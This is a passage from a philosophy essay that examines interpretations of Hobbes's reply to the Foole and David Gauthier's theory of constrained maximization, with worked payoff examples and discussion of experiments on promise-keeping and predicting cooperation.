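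The prudential reading also conflicts with a note that Hobbes added in 1647 to his earlier treatise *De Cive*, to which Abizadeh (2018) draws attention in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*. In the note, Hobbes rejects the view that being obliged is the same as being tied to one's obligation. He says that a contract obliges a man, meaning that "he ought to performe for his promise sake," whereas the law ties him by making him afraid of punishment. Similarly, he says that an oath may give a person a stronger motive to keep a covenant but does not add to the obligation. The remark about fear may therefore explain only why people keep their word, not why they are obliged to.

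### A rule against fresh calculation

Darwall (2008), in *Hobbes IV*, a set of lecture notes, finds two lines of thought in *Leviathan*. One is that whoever makes a covenant has, by definition, an obligation to keep it. The other is that a law of nature requires people to keep covenants because doing so preserves their lives. The two are hard to reconcile. My words can't make my survival less important, so if my right to do whatever I judge best for my survival depends on that importance, it is unclear how I could lay the right down.

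Darwall's solution uses the rule egoism that Kavka attributed to Hobbes. The rule here is to keep covenants except where doing so threatens one's life. If others can tell how a person makes decisions, the only reliable way for him to be known as a covenant-keeper may be to become one. Once such a person makes a covenant, he should no longer use his own judgment of his interest to decide whether to keep it. The right of nature was the liberty to act on that judgment, so in this sense he has laid down that right.

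Darwall's reading makes ingenious use of self-interest alone, and it also gives some content to the idea of a just man, whose will follows the rule rather than the benefit he can see. But the rule exists for his own sake. Someone who resolves to run every morning, and not to reconsider when it rains, may be wise to stick to his resolution. If he stays in bed, he breaks a good rule but wrongs nobody. Similarly, Darwall's reading explains why the freed prisoner should stop calculating, but it doesn't give the captor any claim to the ransom.

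### A duty created by the covenant

Worsnip's "middle way" separates the reason for making a covenant from the reason for keeping it. He argues that people have only self-interested reasons before they covenant, including their reasons for covenanting, but that the covenant then creates an obligation that does not depend on their interests. He compares them to a man who takes up a sport only for the glory of winning. The man may still think that by joining the game he undertook not to cheat, even if he could be certain nobody would find out.

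Worsnip supports this with Hobbes's account of what subjects may refuse to do. A subject may refuse to kill or accuse himself, even if the sovereign is so powerful that the subject would do better to submit. But he may not refuse a dangerous task if his refusal would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. Self-interest does not explain the difference. According to Worsnip, the subject may not refuse such a task because he covenanted for protection, and so committed himself to upholding what provides it.

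The reply to the Foole is harder for Worsnip to explain, because there Hobbes takes "against reason" to mean against the benefit of the party who has to perform. Worsnip thinks Hobbes adopts the Foole's own use of "reason" because an appeal to duty would not impress him. He points out that in the later Latin edition Hobbes asks whether the deceiver acts with reason *and* for his own good, which no longer treats the two as the same thing. This is plausible, but Worsnip is less convincing when he says that an act "tends" to a man's destruction if it would destroy him were others to do the same, however unlikely that is. In the reply, Hobbes judges an act by what a man could foresee and reckon on, which depends on what other people are likely to do.

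It is also unclear when these obligations begin. Hobbes says that nothing is unjust before there is a government, yet in the reply he counts a covenant as real if one party has already performed. Worsnip suggests that either the second party becomes obliged once the first has performed, because the usual fear of being cheated has gone, or Hobbes made a mistake. The ransom example favours the first explanation, since Hobbes places it in the state of nature and the captor has already released his prisoner.

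Worsnip deliberately leaves open how a covenant can create an obligation. Abizadeh tries to explain this by distinguishing reasons of the good, which concern a person's own preservation and happiness, from reasons of the right, for which a person is accountable to someone else. In *De Cive*, Hobbes uses building a house on sand as an example of imprudence. Bystanders may call the builder a fool, but he owes them no answer. If he had covenanted with a client to build the house on rock, the client could demand that he do so, and could demand an excuse, an apology or compensation if he didn't. On Abizadeh's reading, the laws of nature by themselves give us only reasons of the good, while covenants give us reasons of the right.

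Abizadeh denies that Hobbes could derive the second kind from the first. It may well be useful for people to be able to bind themselves to each other, but that does not show that they can, just as the fact that a benevolent God would be good for us does not show that one exists. The power to bind oneself comes instead from signs between people. If I act so that you reasonably take me to be willing to bind myself, and you accept, I am bound, whatever I privately intended.

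Prudence still limits what a person can bind himself to do. Nobody can reasonably take a man's words to mean that he gives up defending his life, so a covenant not to defend it is void. A soldier who enlists can't later excuse himself by pleading timidity. But if a whole army surprises his small company, he may surrender or run.

Of these readings, Abizadeh's best fits what Hobbes says about injury and release. It also fits chapter 14, where the bonds that oblige people are signs of the will, given to someone who accepts them. Its weak point is the further claim that this obligation has its own ground, separate from prudence. Abizadeh presents that ground as implicit in Hobbes, and admits that Hobbes was not always explicit about the distinction between the two kinds of reason or fully aware of its implications. On this reading, Hobbes still needs his reply to the Foole. Because Hobbes thinks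 people can be moved only by what appears good to them, Abizadeh holds that Hobbes had to make duty and interest coincide, even though neither grounds the other.

### Reciprocity

S. A. Lloyd's 2009 book, which both Worsnip and Abizadeh criticise, gives duty a much larger role. As Worsnip describes her view, a person acts against reason when he does what he would judge someone else unjustified in doing. The laws of nature follow from this principle. They serve the good of humanity and can require a person to act against his own good.

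Hobbes does write that the laws of nature all come down to not doing to another what you would not have done to yourself. He advises a man who finds other people's actions too heavy in the balance to swap them with his own, so that self-love adds nothing to the weight. But he also says that someone who kept all his promises when nobody else did would bring about his own ruin, "contrary to the ground of all laws of Nature." Lloyd replies that Hobbes is describing when the duty to act lapses, not what the duty is for. Abizadeh answers that Hobbes identifies the ground as preservation in the same sentence. On Abizadeh's reading, the golden rule is a convenient guide to these laws because being disposed to follow it promotes peace, which helps preserve the person who follows it.

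The servant's case is also awkward for Lloyd. The servant would surely object to going without the money if he were the stranger, so a test of reciprocity seems to give both the master and the stranger a complaint. But Hobbes says that the servant could not injure the stranger. Lloyd can reply that she distinguishes natural duties from obligations, which depend on covenants, but then the covenant, rather than reciprocity, explains the injury.

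### Did Hobbes believe his own argument?

Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, thinks it is a mistake to look for one consistent theory of obligation in Hobbes. He argues that Hobbes treated obligation as mechanical in his early works. Deliberation was like weighing things on scales, and a person who sincerely willed a contract was physically bound to carry it out. The only problem was people who pretended to will it. By *Leviathan*, Hobbes accepted that someone could break a contract he had really willed. He therefore needed a reason why this was wrong, and the only one he had was prudence.

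Kiesselbach finds signs that Hobbes knew this was not enough. Hobbes's remark about a will framed by justice, which Kiesselbach calls a slip, appeals to something other than benefit. In the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, Hobbes cut the words saying that the covenant-breaker declares his opinion, which were the weakest part of the reply. He also never asks what happens if the breaker is safe.

Some of this evidence is weak, though Hobbes's silence about the safe breaker is harder to explain away. Hoekstra saw the same cut as a small adjustment, and the remark about the just man is a slip only if Hobbes meant prudence to be the sole source of obligation. Kiesselbach says *Leviathan* no longer mentions "natural obligation," but Abizadeh quotes the phrase from chapter 30. Hobbes also treated obligation as more than mechanics several years before *Leviathan*, in his 1647 note about performing for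 the promise's sake.

### If the prisoner cannot be caught

Suppose the freed prisoner can afford the ransom, the captor cannot trace him, and nobody at home knows about the promise. On the prudential reading, he has no obligation once the risk of not paying is small enough, and he would be foolish to pay. On Darwall's reading, he should pay without reopening the question if having such a rule serves him better than deciding case by case, but otherwise he has no obligation. On both readings, Hobbes's whole account of obligation depends on the reply to the Foole.

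According to Worsnip, the man owes the ransom even if he is certain to get away with keeping it, and if Hobbes's reply to the Foole fails, that means only that Hobbes could not persuade an egoist to pay. On Abizadeh's reading of Hobbes, the man is also answerable to the captor in particular, although the captor will never be able to call him to account. Lloyd would have him consider whether he would blame his own prisoner for doing the same. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes had no answer for this man and knew it. Hobbes's text gives good support to the view that the man wrongs his captor, but it offers little that would move him to pay if he does not mind doing wrong.

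## How does Gauthier make keeping agreements rational?

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to give the freed prisoner a reason to pay without asking him to care about anyone else. He accepted that a rational person tries to satisfy his own preferences as fully as he can. But he thought the Foole had asked his question too late, when it was already time to perform. He thought a person should ask, before making any agreements, what kind of agent it is in his interest to be. His answer was someone who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same, because people will make agreements with him that they would refuse to a cheat. For example, a captor will not free a prisoner if he can tell that the prisoner will never pay.

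### Fair terms

A hard negotiator could easily exploit an agent who kept every bargain that left her slightly better off, so Gauthier needed a standard of fairness. Because he hoped to derive morality from the bargain, he could not assume a moral standard, so he looked for terms that self-interested bargainers would all accept.

Suppose two villages on opposite banks of a river can run a ferry only if they cooperate. They are considering four timetables. The table gives each village's weekly gain compared with having no ferry, and its relative concession, which is the share of its greatest possible gain that it gives up.

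| Timetable | Gain to A | Gain to B | A's concession | B's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 83% | 0% |

Under timetable 2, B gets 50 out of a possible 80, so it concedes 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. The largest concession is 75 per cent under timetable 1, 37.5 under timetable 2, 50 under timetable 3 and 83 under timetable 4, so the villages choose timetable 2. If the gains were sums of money, timetable 1 would produce the largest total and timetable 3 the most even split. Gauthier compares proportions because the gains are utilities, which measure how strongly each party prefers an outcome, and A's and B's utilities have no common unit. B cannot reasonably insist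 that A give up half its possible gain when no village has to give up more than 37.5 per cent under timetable 2.

In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his parties instead look for the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. This gives the same answer in the ferry example, since a village that concedes 37.5 per cent of its possible gain keeps 62.5 per cent.

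The result depends on where the parties start. Suppose men from A had been taking 50 a week from B by force, and A offers to stop once the villages agree on a timetable. A now starts from 50 and B from −50. A would refuse timetable 4, which gives it only 20, so the most B can get is 60, from timetable 3. Under timetable 1, A concedes nothing and B concedes 40 of a possible gain of 110, or 36 per cent. Under timetable 2, A would concede 40 of a possible gain of 70, or 57 per cent. The same rule therefore selects timetable 1, and A gains an extra 40 a week because it used to rob B.

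Gauthier excludes this with the Lockean proviso, which says that no one may better his own position by worsening another's. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that Gauthier allows a party to worsen another's position only to avoid worsening its own. A party usually counts as worsening another's position if the other would have fared better in that party's absence. Village B would be 50 a week richer if village A did not exist, so the robbery violates the proviso, and both villages must start from 0. A does not violate it by declining to help with a ferry, because B would have no ferry if A did not exist either.

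The proviso is meant to secure compliance, since coerced parties have little reason to comply once the coercion ends. But if A can go back to robbing B, that threat gives B a motive to comply, and A has no obvious reason to disregard its own strength. Uzan-Milofsky objects more broadly that Gauthier builds morality into the bargain by assuming that the parties already pursue mutual advantage, which gives them equal bargaining power.

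### Two kinds of agent

The Foole would agree to timetable 2 and then leave the other village to do the rowing. Gauthier answers him by comparing two dispositions.

A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff for himself. A constrained maximizer will do her part in a joint plan if two conditions hold:

1. If everyone followed the plan, she would do at least as well as if everyone acted separately, and about as well as minimax relative concession would have her do.
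2. Given what she actually expects the others to do, she expects to do better by following the plan than she would if everyone acted separately.

If either condition fails, she chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff, as a straightforward maximizer would. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, quotes Gauthier's shorter version, that her choice must be "a fair optimizing response" to what she expects of the others whenever such a response is available.

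The second condition is that keeping the agreement has a higher expected payoff than no cooperation at all. With the standard payoffs, each party gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that party gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a constrained maximizer thinks her partner will keep the agreement with probability *s*, she expects 2*s* from keeping it. Without cooperation she would get 1, so she keeps the agreement if *s* is above one half. Breaking it would still give her 1 more whatever her partner did, but she does not choose on that basis. A straightforward maximizer does, so he breaks the agreement even when he is sure his partner will keep it.

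Gauthier calls people narrowly compliant if they cooperate only on terms that are at least nearly fair, and broadly compliant if they cooperate on any terms that leave them better off than not cooperating. If village B were broadly compliant, it would run the ferry on timetable 1 for a gain of 20. Once village A knew this, it would have no reason to offer anything better. Gauthier holds that only narrow compliance is rational among equally rational people.

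### Why this is not concern for reputation

A constrained maximizer differs from a straightforward maximizer who takes a long view. In the repeated game that supports Hobbes's reply to the Foole, each party keeps the covenant because it would lose more later than it would gain by a breach now, so it is still a straightforward maximizer. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) quotes Gauthier's remark that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise."

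Suppose Hume's second farmer has harvested his corn and is leaving the district for good tomorrow. No one where he is going will ever hear how he treated his neighbour. If he kept his word only for the sake of later harvests, he will now stay at home, whereas a constrained maximizer will still help, although he spends a day working and gains nothing.

He has already benefited, because his neighbour saw what sort of man he was and helped him the day before. Reputation would not be enough for Gauthier, because it is based on past conduct, and a patient cheat can build an excellent reputation and then exploit it in a single large breach. The neighbour has to detect the disposition itself, which is much harder to know.

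### If people could see through each other

Gauthier begins with transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. A straightforward maximizer then gets a payoff of 1 from every interaction, since nobody will cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer gets 2 whenever she meets another constrained maximizer and 1 otherwise. She therefore does at least as well overall as the straightforward maximizer, and better if she ever meets one of the other constrained maximizers.

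The Foole might answer that he would do better still by taking 3 from every constrained maximizer he met. Haji reports Gauthier's reply that the chance of other people cooperating depends on one's own disposition. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate, so a cheat they recognize gets no chance to exploit them.

This reasoning has a gap even for transparent agents. If two people will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, then both refusing fits their dispositions as well as both cooperating. They need some further reason to expect the better result. Gauthier assumes they will find one, and an explicit agreement might provide it.

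Real people are not transparent. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Derek Parfit pointed out that Gauthier, in an earlier version of his argument, had tacitly assumed that they were. Gauthier replied by assuming only that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty.

### The central condition

Suppose people meet partners at random, and let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize him and is exploited. Each person gets 1 from a meeting that involves neither cooperation nor exploitation.

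A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they cooperate, which gives her 1 more than she would otherwise get. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he exploits her, which costs her 1. She therefore expects

1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting constrained maximizers. He meets one with probability *r* and succeeds with probability *q*, and each success gives him 2 more than he would otherwise get. He expects

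1 + 2*rq*.

Constraint pays if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Adding (1 − *r*)*q* to both sides and dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

The 2 reflects the temptation to cheat, since a successful cheat gains twice as much as a successful cooperator. The other term reflects the losses that constrained maximizers suffer when others cheat them, and it grows as cheats become more common.

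Gauthier's measure of translucency, as Uzan-Milofsky explains, is the ratio *p*/*q*. The same reasoning shows how high it must be with other payoffs. Let successful cheating be worth 1 and being the victim 0, and write *u*″ for the payoff from cooperation and *u*′ for the payoff without it. Constraint then pays if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

Dividing the standard payoffs by 3 gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Then 1 − *u*′ is 2/3, while *u*′ and *u*″ − *u*′ are both 1/3, so the general condition reduces to 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*, as it should.

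| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 101 |

When half the population are constrained maximizers, constraint is rational only if they are more than three times as likely to cooperate when they meet each other as to be exploited when they meet a cheat. Gauthier concludes that constraint is the rational disposition if there are enough constrained maximizers and they can identify one another reasonably well. He separately claims that their choices are rational too.

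### When constrained maximizers are rare

The condition is hardest to meet for the first few people to adopt the disposition. Since 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r* equals 1 + 1/*r*, constraint is advantageous only if *r*, the share of constrained maximizers, is greater than 1/(*p*/*q* − 1). If *p*/*q* is 6, that share must be more than one in five. Constrained maximizers then do better than cheats, which gives more people reason to join them, but below one in five they do worse, and those who notice have reason to give up. If *p*/*q* is 2 or less, constraint is not advantageous at any share.

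Choosing a disposition is therefore much like an assurance game, in which each person does well to be constrained if enough others are. Gauthier claimed that a population of constrained maximizers would be rationally stable. The calculation supports him if people read each other well enough, but a population of straightforward maximizers is stable too. A lone constrained maximizer in that population has nobody to cooperate with and will sometimes mistake a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one and be exploited. If there were a few others like her, she could improve her chances by dealing mainly with them, because her prospects depend on the share of constrained maximizers among the people she meets.

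Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. This limit is serious because the newcomer can take *r* as given and work out which disposition suits her, but if everybody chooses at once, *r* depends on their choices and none of them can know it beforehand.

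Franssen also adds accidental exploitation to the model. One constrained maximizer may trust another who has mistaken her for a cheat and breaks the agreement to protect himself. With the standard payoffs, this does not change the threshold, provided *p* is defined as the chance that a constrained maximizer trusts another one and *q* as the chance that she trusts a cheat. A partner's cooperation always raises her payoff by 2 and her own lowers it by 1, so two constrained maximizers each expect 1 + 2*p* − *p*, or 1 + *p*, as before. This version is easier to compare with experiments because it requires only a record of whom people trusted.

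These calculations involve two parties at a time. Uzan-Milofsky asks how a constrained maximizer should act in a group and gives the example of athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. If an athlete suspects one rival of cheating, he cannot take steroids against that rival and stay clean against the rest. It may also be hard or expensive to stop a cheat from using a road or a lighthouse that others have paid for. She points out that Gauthier has not achieved much if he replaces Hobbes's system of enforcement with a costly system of exclusion.

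### How well people read each other

Gauthier's argument depends on people being good at telling who will cheat them. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, tested this with students at Cornell University. The students met in groups of three and had half an hour to get to know each other. Each student then played a single prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two, choosing in private and predicting what the other player would do.

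About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. The students' predictions of cooperation were right about 81 per cent of the time, only a little better than the 74 per cent expected from random guessing. Their predictions of defection were right about 57 per cent of the time, more than double the 26 per cent expected from guessing. So after a short conversation, the students could predict each other's choices to some extent.

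The students could not read each other well enough to meet Gauthier's condition. The percentages imply that they expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of cooperators and from about 60 per cent of defectors. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximizers and the defectors as straightforward ones, *p*/*q* is about 1.5. With 74 per cent of the population constrained, the standard payoffs require a ratio of about 2.35. At this accuracy, a constrained maximizer would average about 1.5 per dealing and a straightforward maximizer nearly 1.9.

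This comparison is rough. A student may have cooperated out of kindness she would have shown anyone, and a student who defected may have been a constrained maximizer who distrusted her partner. The experiment also measured what people did on one occasion, whereas Gauthier needs people to detect a lasting disposition. Still, for his argument to hold, most of the defectors whose partners wrongly expected them to cooperate must not have been cheats.

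The threshold also depends on how much there is to gain. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 10 instead of 2, a successful cheat gets 11, and the other payoffs stay at 1 and 0. The general condition requires *p*/*q* to exceed 10/9 + (1 − *r*)/(9*r*), which is about 1.2 when half the population is constrained. The students' ratio of 1.5 would be enough if constrained maximizers made up more than about 22 per cent of the population. Modest skill at reading people can therefore make constraint rational when cooperation produces a great deal and cheating adds little more.

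In *We Can See Inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) again reported accurate predictions after a face-to-face meeting when the players knew that the game was coming. Advance notice matters because it gives a player who means to defect a reason to hide it during the conversation. But Gauthier needs more than better-than-chance prediction, since a person can predict better than chance and still trust many cheats.

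People who only watch may be worse at predicting cooperation. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, had observers watch contestants play a prisoner's dilemma on a television game show. On average, the observers put the chance of cooperation only seven percentage points higher for contestants who went on to cooperate than for those who defected. They did correctly expect more cooperation from contestants who had volunteered a promise. None of these experiments measures how well one government can judge whether another will cooperate.

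Believing that others can read our intentions may affect our behaviour even if they can't. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, model players who think that a decision to defect might be visible to their partner, who may sense their guilt. They show that this assumption can reproduce many patterns of human behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. If a player expects her partner to cooperate, but thinks there is a chance *a* that he would notice if she switched to defection and would then defect too, defecting gives her 3(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 3 − 2*a*, on average. Cooperating gives her 2, so she does at least as well by cooperating if *a* is one half or more. This may help to explain why people cooperate, but such a player is maximizing in the ordinary way. If she found out that her partner couldn't detect a switch, she would have no reason to keep cooperating.

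### Why people keep promises

Constrained maximizers would be rare in practice if people kept their word only when somebody might find out. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) studied promises that people could break without harming themselves later. Pairs of participants exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the decision. The decider could then keep 14 and leave the partner nothing, or take 10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of 12. Many participants promised in advance to choose the generous option.

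Vanberg tested whether deciders kept these promises because they had made them or because they did not want to disappoint people who were counting on them. After the messages, he gave half the deciders a new partner. The decider knew about the switch and could see what, if anything, someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner did not know about the switch, so their expectations stayed the same. Among deciders who had made a promise, roughly three-quarters chose generously when they kept the same partner, but only a little over half did after a switch. Whether the new partner had received a promise from someone else made no significant difference.

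So these people treated their promise as something they owed to the person they had given it to, much like a directed duty, and were not simply avoiding disappointing others. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and Expectations*, later found that expectations do matter when the promise is one's own. They varied how much promisees could count on performance, and promisors behaved more generously when they thought the promisee expected more. Both experiments show that many people will give up money to keep a promise even when they will not suffer for breaking it. This helps Gauthier with *r*, the share of people who are constrained, but not with the problem of identifying them. It also does not show that they became this way because it benefited them.

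### Should a rational agent exploit the innocent?

Some people cooperate with everyone, including those who cheat them. A constrained maximizer who meets such a person cooperates, since the terms are fair and she expects to benefit. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson asked whether cooperating with such a person is rational by Gauthier's own standard. He modelled the players as simple computer programs that could examine one another. One of them, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with players who would not cooperate unless it did. It therefore cooperates with constrained maximizers and others of its own kind, but breaks its agreements with unconditional cooperators.

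With the standard payoffs and transparent players, the two dispositions earn the following.

| | Meets an unconditional cooperator | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a reciprocal cooperator | Meets a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse, and does better whenever it meets someone who would have forgiven the breach. Gauthier tells us to choose the disposition with the higher expected payoff, so he seems committed to choosing this one. Danielson accepted that conclusion, but it is uncomfortable for a theory meant to derive morality, because the people who lose are those who keep their agreements with everyone.

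Gauthier might reply that decent people would refuse to deal with anyone they saw exploiting the innocent. The reciprocal cooperator loses 1 from each refusal and gains 1 from each unconditional cooperator it exploits, so exploitation would bring no net gain if the reciprocal cooperator met at least as many people who refused as people it could exploit. But each person who refuses also loses 1, since the reciprocal cooperator would have kept its agreement with her. If she cares only about her own payoff, she needs some further reason to accept that loss for the sake of people whose exploitation does her no harm.

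## If a disposition is rational to have, is it rational to act on?

Suppose people read each other well enough to meet Gauthier's condition on *p*/*q*, so that constrained maximization is the disposition that serves a person best. The farmer who leaves the district tomorrow has already harvested his own corn, and he would still lose a day by helping his neighbour. Gauthier thinks it is rational for him to help, and his argument has two premises.

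1. It is rational to be a constrained maximizer.
2. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

In a passage of *Morals by Agreement* that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier identified rationality with maximizing "at the level of dispositions to choose," and judged particular choices by that standard. On this view, keeping an agreement can be rational even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. The Foole can accept that a self-interested person has reason to become trustworthy if a trustworthy character is worth having. He can still deny that it is rational to do what a trustworthy person does once the other side has kept its part of the agreement.

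### Rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued against the second premise with cases in which a person has good reason to make himself act irrationally. In one, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid arrest. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and that the man cannot call the police, and prepares to leave. While drugged, the man acts irrationally, beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

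Taking the drug was rational. Gauthier thought the crazy acts were rational too, since they convinced the robber that threats would not work. Parfit therefore changed the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows its effects. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it still results from a disposition that is in the man's interest. The second premise therefore implies that burning them is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

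His other case concerns two people on a desert island who can each tell how the other is disposed to act. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages it. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier accepted that it was rational to refuse and die.

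Gauthier later held that people need not keep a disposition that has turned out to make their lives worse. Parfit answered by supposing that ignoring threats had once saved the castaway's life. Acquiring the disposition has then benefited him on the whole, even if it kills him today, so on Gauthier's view he should still ignore the threat. Parfit adds that rescuers have just landed on the beach and will soon free anyone still alive, so Gauthier can't reply that death is better than slavery.

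A natural repair is to ask whether the disposition benefits the person now. The castaway may then hand over the coconut, but the farmer may also stay at home. Being trustworthy benefited him while his neighbour was deciding whether to help, but today he would do better without it. MacIntosh makes the same point about acquiring dispositions. If it is rational to become a constrained maximizer before the neighbour helps, then by the same reasoning it is rational to become a straightforward maximizer afterwards.

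| It is rational to act on a disposition if | The castaway whose life it once saved | The departing farmer |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it seemed likely to benefit you | refuses and dies | helps |
| acquiring it has benefited you on the whole | refuses and dies | helps |
| having it benefits you now | hands over the coconut | stays at home |

Gauthier wants the castaway to live and the farmer to help, but none of these principles gives him both results. He might say that a trustworthy man cannot set aside his character for an afternoon. Parfit replies that if the castaway could not bring himself to part with the coconut, that might excuse him from some criticism without making his refusal rational. The same would be true of a farmer who could not bring himself to stay at home.

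### The toxin and the button

The man with the robber could change himself by taking a drug. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined someone who has to change himself simply by making up his mind. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink if you have the intention at midnight.

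Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink it.

This puzzle challenges both of Gauthier's premises. If a reason to intend something is not a reason to do it, the second premise is false. And if rational people cannot intend what they expect to have no reason to do, they may be unable to become constrained maximizers just by seeing that it would benefit them. They would need a drug or years of training, and a defense of the first premise would have to take the drawbacks of those into account.

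Joseph Carlsmith tests the second premise with a simpler case. Someone offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" You press it and get the money, and then your roommate shouts the word. Carlsmith is inclined to say that tearing out your hair is not rational, although pressing the button was.

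He thinks it matters that the payment depended only on pressing the button, not on a prediction of what you would do later. The farmer's neighbour, by contrast, helped because he expected help in return. Carlsmith is fairly comfortable accepting a loss in cases like the farmer's. The button is a counterexample to the general claim that any disposition worth having is worth acting on, but it leaves open a narrower claim about dispositions that benefit us because others foresee what we will do.

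### Resolving, or coming to want something else

Edward McClennen answers that a rational person can simply resolve to carry out a plan and then do so. He calls this resolute choice, and in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* he takes up Gauthier's claim that a disposition to cooperate can be rational. McClennen contrasts the resolute agent with a sophisticated one, who predicts his later temptations and rejects any plan he would not complete. With the standard payoffs, a sophisticated farmer sees that he would not return his neighbour's help, so he cannot honestly offer to. He harvests alone and gets 1. A resolute farmer plans to return the help, does so because that was the plan, and gets 2.

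People carry out many of their plans this way, without drugs or hypnosis. MacIntosh objects that the farmer who still prefers to stay at home after his neighbour has helped him has no evident reason to keep his resolution. McClennen can reply that someone who reconsiders everything cannot make plans at all, but the Foole needs to reconsider only one decision.

MacIntosh thinks *Morals by Agreement* is ambiguous about what a disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes the farmer help regardless of what he wants at the time. His help would then be predictable but neither voluntary nor rational by Gauthier's own definition. Gauthier defines a rational choice as one that satisfies the chooser's present preferences. Or the disposition might consist of new preferences. The farmer would then help because he wanted to, so he would not be constraining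 himself.

MacIntosh recommends that the farmer come to value, for its own sake, cooperating with people who have the same preference. If he values it at 2 units, keeping his word to such a person is worth 4 to him and breaking it is worth 3, so he helps. He has no wish to change back once the neighbour has done his part, because he would wish that only if he wanted the extra day more than he now does. Cheats cannot exploit him, since the new preference does not extend to them.

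This removes the gap between having the disposition and acting on it, but only because two people with these preferences are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. MacIntosh also admits that some people may be unable to acquire such a preference. They could at most give themselves a mechanism, and cooperating would still be irrational for them. So his proposal shows why a person might want to become someone who likes keeping agreements, but it doesn't give the Foole, with the preferences he has now, any reason to keep one.

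### Gauthier's test for carrying out a plan

Gauthier had applied the inference to nuclear deterrence in a 1984 paper, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality." He supposed that a country could rationally intend to retaliate because the intention would probably prevent an attack. He concluded that if an attack came anyway, retaliating would be rational, even though pointless and suicidal.

According to Parfit, David Lewis agreed that the intention to retaliate was rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit thinks this misdescribes the policy, because deterrence works through the intention, and when it succeeds nobody retaliates. Even with promises, which people do have to keep, he regards the acts that leave them worse off as unwelcome side effects of a disposition that has already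 brought its benefits.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats. When a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it has left him worse off. If he carried out the threat, he would be ignoring this. The farmer whose neighbour has helped him has learned no such thing, since his promise worked as he hoped.

Gauthier now assessed courses of action unified by an intention, rather than dispositions in general. His test for someone who must choose after making a commitment has three steps.

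1. He finds out whether any of his options conflicts with the commitment, meaning that he could not have made it while intending to take that option. A sincere promise to help conflicts with staying at home.
2. He compares how well his life will go if he keeps the commitment with how well he would expect it to have gone if he had never committed himself.
3. If keeping it is at least as good, he chooses the best option that is compatible with it. If keeping it is worse, the commitment has proved foolish, and he does whatever is best for him now.

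The farmer's promise passes the test, so he should help. He gets 2 by keeping it and would have got 1 by making no promise and harvesting alone. The comparison leaves out the 3 he could get by staying at home, because he could not sincerely promise help while planning to do that.

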